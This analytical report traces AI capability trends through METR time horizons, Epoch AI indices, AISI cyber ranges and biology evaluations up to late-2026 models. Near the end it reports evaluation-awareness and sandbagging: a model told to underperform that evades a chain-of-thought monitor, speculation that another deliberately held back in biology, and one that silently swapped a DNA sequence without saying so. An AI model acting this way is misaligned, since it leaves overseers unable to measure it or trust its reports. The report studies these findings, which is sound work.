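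On the same scores, the size of the acceleration depends heavily on the baseline. From o1-preview to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's reasoning models gained about 13.5 points a year. That is 2.4 times the chat models' pace if the chat series starts with GPT-4, but only about 1.4 times if it starts with GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the difference comes from slow progress in the year after GPT-4. How slow it was is uncertain, because Epoch AI scores the June 2023 version of GPT-4 four points lower than the March version.

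The estimated break date is also sensitive to which models are included. Refitting the trend in METR's series thousands of times, each time randomly dropping a fifth of the record-setting models, gives a median break date of late April 2024. The middle half of the dates runs from February to May 2024, the earliest 5% reach back to the start of 2023, and 95% fall before mid-May 2024. These dates make it harder to attribute the break to o1-preview, which came out in September, but they also conflict with Epoch AI's October date for the same series. GPT-4o came out on 13 May, so the estimate may depend on that one model.

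### What the scales add

METR's figures show a faster trend when the starting date is later. According to METR, the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

In a note by METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the measure warned that many people overstate its precision. For example, when METR changed its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, without any change in the models. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the trend is slightly different because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

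The recent part of the curve depends on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range of one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 scored. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly more capable. Because the data can barely separate those two models, it can't date a change of pace to within a few months.

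Time horizon estimates also depend on the statistical model used to fit them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a fitting mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Counterintuitively, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR edited the data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates, and failures on easy tasks make the curve slope gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter length.

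Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the same model's estimate by 40%, to just over 7 hours. METR traced this mainly to a few optimisation tasks that the model did very well on and that Anthropic said it had not trained on. A 40% cut removes about 0.74 of a doubling (log₂(1/0.6)), or about two months of progress at 89 days per doubling. These choices therefore affect estimates of what one model can do more than they affect the conclusion about whether the pace rose.

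A more serious possibility is that steady improvement looks like acceleration because the tests changed. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on tasks with ten independent steps rises from about 35% to 60%. METR's shortest tasks are single software actions and its longer ones are chains of many steps, so scores could start to climb faster when models move from the first kind to the second. Epoch AI's index could also start to rise faster because many of the harder mathematics and coding tests date from 2024 onwards. If so, the agreement between the two series is weaker evidence of a break than it seems. WeirdML, a single test that didn't go through such a change, shows no break.

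This objection matters less for risk. An attack on a network is a chain of steps, so a model that completes far more long tasks is more dangerous even if some underlying ability has improved at a constant pace.

### Two S-shaped curves

A rival account treats the fast trend as temporary. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, model the time horizon h of a reasoning model released on date d as

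h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and the γ terms are constants. For a chat model, the part in brackets equals 1. Both b and r follow S-shaped curves, which rise roughly exponentially at first and then level off. Because the two multiply, a new technology can keep the total growing after an older one has stalled, but progress stops once both have leveled off unless there is another breakthrough.

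When fitted to METR's data, the base curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, reasoning training produced a temporary break in the trend. Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast. They tested the fit only on the data used to make it, and their model has more parameters than METR's exponential.

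They also fitted one S-shaped curve to the whole series, with its midpoint on 6 June 2025, but later results have refuted that fit. Such a curve can at most double after its midpoint. On the original tasks, METR estimated 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 109 for Grok 4 (July 2025), so the ceiling would be roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on those tasks in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the newer set, and even the estimate without public tasks is about twice the ceiling.

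The two-curve version is harder to reject because its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026. But that exponential was too slow. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025 gives about four hours for February 2026, a third of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts made a month or so earlier, when Claude Opus 4.5 was in the lead, already felt much too conservative.

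*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives METR's general reply to S-shaped fits. METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, and the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports this more cautious view. It fits four trends to METR's task results, including one that levels off, and finds that they fit past results equally well but give very different forecasts. A METR researcher objected that most of them would fit the data from 2019 onward badly. When older AI models were included, the four trends still fit almost equally well, but the series had a visible kink that no single smooth trend fit well. The analysis therefore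 supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the pace changed, but leaves open how long the faster pace will last.

METR's current tasks may not be able to settle whether the trend broke in 2024, because the two forecasts diverge at about the point where the tasks stop giving reliable measurements. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

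### Hacking: from eight months to under five

Hacking is the dangerous capability with the best trend data. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 50% success doubled about every eight months, rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter.

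In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, using an 80% success rate and up to 2.5 million tokens per task. At that rate the time horizon grows 5.9-fold each year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier estimate of eight months. The earlier series included more than a year of chat models, while the later one started when reasoning models arrived, so the revision doesn't mean that progress sped up between November and February. Because AISI chose that starting point, its estimate is consistent with a break in late 2024 but doesn't test for one.

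AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR's software results give 4.2 months over the same period at the same success rate. The main weakness is that only six of AISI's tasks are eight hours or longer.

A separate study by Lyptus Research used METR's method and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it found that hacking time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Because the longer period includes the faster recent years, the pace before 2024 must have been slower than the 9.8-month figure, with a doubling about every 14 months if the two trend lines meet in 2024. The study is better evidence of acceleration than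 AISI's revision because it applied the same method to both periods, but it too used a fixed starting year instead of estimating when the change came.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them. AISI couldn't say whether this was an isolated jump or a faster trend, and its tasks were too short to measure how far above the earlier trends the two models were. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

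Earlier models could already reason at length, so the introduction of reasoning training can't explain this lead. AISI also found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a previously unsolved cyber range in three of ten attempts. Results can therefore jump between versions of the same named model, so release dates are only a rough guide to when a capability appeared.

### Biology has milestones but no doubling time

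AISI has tracked models' abilities in biology over a similar period, but it compares their performance with that of scientists with PhDs and doesn't estimate how long a task the models can complete. Human working time would be an awkward scale for laboratory work, since cells grow no faster for an expert than for a beginner.

| Test | When a model first passed the mark |
|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with experts | Early 2024 |
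| Written troubleshooting, compared with experts | Mid-2024 |
| Writing a feasible laboratory protocol | Late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images, compared with experts | Mid-2025 |

Models passed the first two marks before o1-preview came out. Protocol writing is the most likely to show an effect of reasoning training, because it involves planning many connected steps. AISI checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. But the date when a score passed a mark doesn't show whether the trend broke, because a steadily rising score would also pass it eventually.

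Scores on the biology questions show no break like the one in the hacking series. Experts scored 38%. Models scored about 40% below that in 2022, matched it in early 2024 and scored up to 60% above it in 2025, or roughly 23%, 38% and 61%. The log-odds of a right answer rose by about 0.7 over the first interval and 0.9 over the second, which is about 0.5 a year in both if the first score dates from mid-2022. The dates are approximate, and three scores are too few to rule out a modest break.

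Epoch AI offers a reason to expect this difference. The measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A program can also check solutions to hacking challenges, but not laboratory advice. AISI found large gains in biology, with the best models almost 90% above experts on troubleshooting by late 2025, but there is no evidence that those gains sped up when reasoning models appeared.

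### Level, slope and cause

Reasoning models probably brought a one-off jump in the level of capability in mathematics and software, though the full o1 shows it more clearly than o1-preview. In Epoch AI's index, o1-preview was only about one point ahead of the chat model Anthropic released six weeks later. In December 2024, the full o1 was eight points ahead of that same model, which equals nearly ten months of progress at the pace of OpenAI's chat models at the time. DeepSeek-R1 led the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 by only three points, and their ranges overlapped. The jump was therefore probably equal to between a few months and a year of ordinary progress, and part of it came from longer computation on each answer. The hacking series can't isolate a jump of this kind, and the biology milestones show none.

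The evidence for a change in the rate of progress is stronger. Progress in mathematics and software has been faster since 2024 than before, and progress in hacking has probably sped up too. The size of the change is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 40% to threefold depending on the scale and the baseline. For biology, the available results don't support a claim of acceleration.

The cause remains unsettled. Epoch AI points out that long reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer arrived within a few months of each other, so a trend line can't separate their effects. Reasoning training is a good explanation for much of the progress after late 2024, since the fastest gains are in the kinds of task it rewards. But it can't be the whole explanation if chat models had already started improving faster in spring 2024.

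## 2026: critical cyber ratings and mixed biology results

By 2026 the leading models all reasoned at length, and evaluators no longer had a current chat model to compare them with. The nearest substitute is to make a reasoning model answer without writing a chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI did this with competition mathematics and found a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. If the result holds, much of Astra's lead in mathematics comes from the network itself rather than from longer thinking. The result doesn't show whether reasoning training or scale improved the network, because Astra also came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI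 says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

It is still possible to compare domains, because OpenAI rates each model in three of them.

| Model | Hacking | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below high |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Critical | High | Below high |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Critical | High | High |

### Hacking: from high to critical in seven months

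In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as high for hacking. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra critical and gave its reasons in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, according to the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

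OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. This is much more direct evidence than a capture-the-flag score. But OpenAI's definition of critical refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and these were two targets. The hundreds of Linux flaws that GPT-6 Cyber exploited in October make the rating easier to accept.

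Anterola and colleagues found that neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has a hacking threshold comparable to OpenAI's critical level, and that Anthropic dropped hacking as a category from its policy in February. Anthropic therefore had no hacking threshold to judge Mythos Preview against when, in April, it became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step range.

### Zero Energy

AISI called that 32-step range The Last Ones. Its simulated network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route through it. On 1 December, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional research company's network split into three separately administered parts, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. The model starts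 on an attacker's computer without login details, and AISI tells it only to recover a reusable form of the administrator's password for the research systems.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The network was harder than the one Mythos Preview had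 finished in three of ten runs.

The jump from no successes to all successes probably exaggerates the improvement in ability, because small gains on each step multiply over a long attack. Tests that score tasks separately show smaller gains. On ExploitGym, for example, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%.

Zero Energy also left out the beginning of an attack. A fault in a router let the models pass off their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and it plans to test an outside starting point separately. Anterola and colleagues' risk model shows how much that could matter. They multiply the chances of success at each phase, and treat getting in as a choice between routes:

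chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance through a software flaw)

If phishing works 10% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 5% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 14.5% of the time. Even a model that always succeeds after getting in would complete only that share of its attacks. But the fault can't easily explain why Astra succeeded and Sol didn't, unless Sol faced a different version of the network.

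The network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, and the models ran without their hacking safeguards. The network was also much smaller and tidier than a real company's. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it may still be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

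### Biology stays at high

GPT-6 Astra's biology rating was still precautionary. OpenAI ran four tests of whether Astra could help novices with laboratory work, and it passed the threshold on all but ProtocolQA. The fourth test, TroubleshootingBench, isn't in the table.

| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
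| ProtocolQA, short answers | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |

The ProtocolQA result is surprising because it is probably only a modest gain over 17 months. A research version of o3 scored 43% on the same questions in April 2025, before OpenAI corrected for contamination.

Refusals make the tacit knowledge score nearly useless on its own, since the two ways of counting them give results almost 27 points apart. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved laboratories, gives a narrower range because it has the same weights as Astra but refuses less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it scored 78.3% on what appears to be the same test, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct. The underlying ability is therefore probably between those figures, which lie on either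 side of the 80% threshold. GPT-4o had scored 69% in August 2024.

OpenAI used four tests of biological design, three of them new, for the critical level, which concerns novel threats and fully automated work. In one test, the model predicts how a change to a protein affects the protein's function. Astra passed none of the thresholds.

Anthropic draws a similar line with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known types of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, could give the first kind of help but not the second. Both companies placed their best autumn models above the threshold for known threats and below the one for novel threats, although they define those thresholds differently.

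### SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in late October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, found mixed changes in biology "rather than a distinct step change".

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | About 61% | About 3 points higher |
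| Updated version, harder to answer by shortcuts | About 61% | About 3 points higher |
| Human pathogens | – | Modestly higher |
| Molecular biology | – | Lower |
| World Class Bio | – | Lower |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | 69.8% | 3 points lower |
| Reproducing published biological AI tools | 77.9% to 106.6% across tasks | – |

The scores on the knowledge tests leave out questions the model refused. The last two rows come from a version without safeguards.

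A change in test settings could produce differences of three points. Infobae reports that in October OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World Class Bio from 61.6% to 59.2%, because SecureBio had run the test with web search on for Astra and off for the other models. The improvement is clearer over a longer period. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test in April, about nine points below GPT-6.2 Astra.

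Other evaluators of GPT-6.2 Astra disagreed with one another. In a review of OpenAI's system card, the blogger thezvi wrote that the model's results on OpenAI's own tests for the high level had regressed slightly, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two experts in pandemic science who had tried to draw new threat ideas from a version without safeguards. They found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything creative or novel.

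SecureBio compared two models released less than three months apart, and hacking ability didn't clearly jump over that interval either. Its finding and the critical hacking rating therefore don't show that hacking jumped while biology stood still. Both models solved Zero Energy, and Irregular's tests showed no improvement, according to thezvi. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper on Zero Energy, though OpenAI charges at least 20% less per token for it, which may explain part of the saving.

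The larger change came between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, when cyber capabilities seem to have improved more than biology capabilities. The ratio of solved to unsolved tasks rose about 1.7-fold on ExploitGym and 3.5-fold on Irregular's challenges. The ratio of right to wrong answers on the Virology Capabilities Test rose only about 1.3-fold, even though that comparison starts one model earlier, with GPT-5.5.

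### AI research reaches high

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally at the high level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level.

The system card lists five tests, according to thezvi. Two initial-stage tests have the model find out why an OpenAI experiment failed and write a small program that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip. The other three have it cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. Thezvi was most struck by a "huge jump" on the training-speed test.

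The first reasoning models were weak at research, but the new tests measure something narrower than research. Four of the five appear to give the model a number to improve, and none requires it to decide what is worth studying. GPT-6.2 Sol scores only slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's general capability index, so a small difference may separate a model rated high from one that isn't.

### Why hacking advanced faster

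Automatic checking probably explains most of the gap between the cyber and biology results, because it lets a developer reward successful attacks in training without paying an expert to judge each attempt. It also helps when the model is in use. On the Zero Energy range, AISI watched both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and repair their own tools, behavior it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. A model can't test its hypotheses this way when it answers a written question about a failed cell culture.

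The parts of biology that a computer can check have also advanced quickly, as this explanation predicts. GPT-Rosalind-6 solved 37.7% of genomic data analysis tasks on the first attempt, up from 16.7% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and its medicinal chemistry score rose from 28.9% to 49.6%. The ratio of solved to unsolved genomics tasks tripled, while virology scores rose only slightly over about the same two generations. These are OpenAI's own figures, at the highest reasoning budget it tried.

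Protein-design results fit the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest models matched or beat specialised software on most computational tests, and that in a partner's laboratory, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose which designs to test. The fall in the screening-evasion score fits the pattern less well, because a program can check that task. But OpenAI has good reason not to train for it, and the drop was small, at three points.

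Saturated tests only partly explain the difference between the biology and cyber results. OpenAI thinks that two of its four biology tests for the high level may be saturated and is considering retiring them. But Astra got more than half the ProtocolQA questions wrong or refused them, and GPT-6.2 Astra still misses nearly 40% of SecureBio's virology questions. Some of those virology questions may have disputed answers, which would put the highest achievable score below 100%. Hacking tests also became saturated because models improved so quickly. Scores on ExploitBench have reached 100%, and the two Astra models can no longer be distinguished by their success rates on Zero Energy.

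Thezvi thinks it more likely, and more worrying, that GPT-6.2 Astra sensed it was being tested in biology and did less than its best. OpenAI found more signs that this model recognises tests than it had found in GPT-6 Astra. It had also tested whether GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate underperformance. When told to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, GPT-6 Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model doing this.

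That shows that the model can underperform when told to, but it isn't evidence that the model chose to. The explanation must also account for why a model would hold back in biology but not in hacking, where it performed well enough to be rated critical. Safety training could be the reason. SecureBio saw an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra replace a dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one without saying so, then continue the task. On a test that scores only the final result, this could look like inability. But the version without safeguards also scored slightly below its predecessor on that test, so safety training can't be the full explanation unless some of its effects remained.

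Written questions require no physical work, so the need for it can't explain slow progress on them. It matters more for how well a score predicts results outside the test, as the novice trials showed. It also makes laboratory feedback too slow and expensive to train on at the scale possible in hacking, though simulation might change that. Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra plan and run several weeks of simulated work on three harmless organisms, and the model operated instruments and recovered from mistakes without help. The simulated laboratory was well equipped, and a real one would fail in ways the software doesn't model. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concern on this test, but it has begun preparing for a model that reaches the critical level in biology.
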